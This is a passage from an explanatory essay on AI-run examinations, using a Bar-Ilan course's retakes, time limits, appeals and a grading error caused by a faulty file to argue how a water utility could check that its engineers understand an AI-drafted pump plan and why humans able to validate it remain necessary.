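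Retakes make scores harder to interpret too. Among Bar-Ilan students who repeated an examination, the median score rose by 11 points. Some may have learned more between attempts, but students mostly asked for a retake after an unusually low score, which would tend to rise on a second attempt even without further learning. If the utility allows a retake, it should limit everyone to two attempts in total and record both results.

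Slow or anxious people may fail unfairly even if they type their answers. At Bar-Ilan, the clock stopped while the AI prepared its next question. Students could choose Hebrew or English, and some were entitled to three extra minutes. Even so, about 10 percent ran out of time. The grading rules protected students who forgot an exact name, and required the AI to favor the student if an answer was ambiguous. The AI would have stopped without giving a grade if a student had written that they were panicking, though nobody did. Most plans aren't urgent, so the utility could allow much more time as long as the engineer stays in the room.

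People also have a right to know what a check requires of them. The utility can publish the five kinds of question, the grading criteria, and old questions with examples of good and poor answers. It only needs to keep secret the conditions, numbers and errors in the next check. Engineers could then complain about a bad standard before it made them fail.

They should also be able to appeal, which means letting them see the questions and their answers. At Bar-Ilan, five of the 23 appeals contested the AI's examination, and staff upheld all five. An appeal reveals the questions, so the utility would have to retire them, but this is a small loss if it writes new ones for each plan anyway.

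### Someone has to know the answers

The Bar-Ilan appeals also uncovered a mistake that affected most of the class. The teachers had supplied a faulty file, and a second AI, which graded the code but not the examination, deducted points from students for the fault in 148 of 216 reviews. Thirteen students appealed, and the course corrected the scores of everyone affected. At the water utility, one engineer might be the only person to take a check. If a mistake in the answer key lost that engineer a point, there would be no other complaints to suggest that the key was wrong.

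Asking the same AI again is a poor way to check the answer key. Engelhardt points out that two runs of a model share its biases, so their agreement is weak evidence. Solving the problem by a different method is better. An engineer could check the tank calculation by hand and simulate the pipe network to test what would happen if a station lost pressure. But someone has to choose what to simulate and recognize when the simulation leaves out something important.

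Some answers can't be checked by calculation. If an engineer proposes starting with one station instead of four, the grader has to judge whether that would make the update safer or just slower. A grader who doesn't understand the pump plan may reward a confident rehearsed answer and reject a correct but unusual one. Bodkin and colleagues expect a similar understanding from their auditors.

A person who can write the five questions and judge the answers could probably have reviewed the plan alone. The check is still worthwhile if the utility needs several people who understand the plan, such as the reviewer and the operators on each shift, or if its best engineer has time to examine only some plans. But it can't replace that engineer. Engelhardt argues that delegation is safe only where the person delegating can still validate the result. If nobody at the utility can validate the pump plan,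 the utility should hire someone who can, or ask the AI for a simpler plan that the staff can understand.
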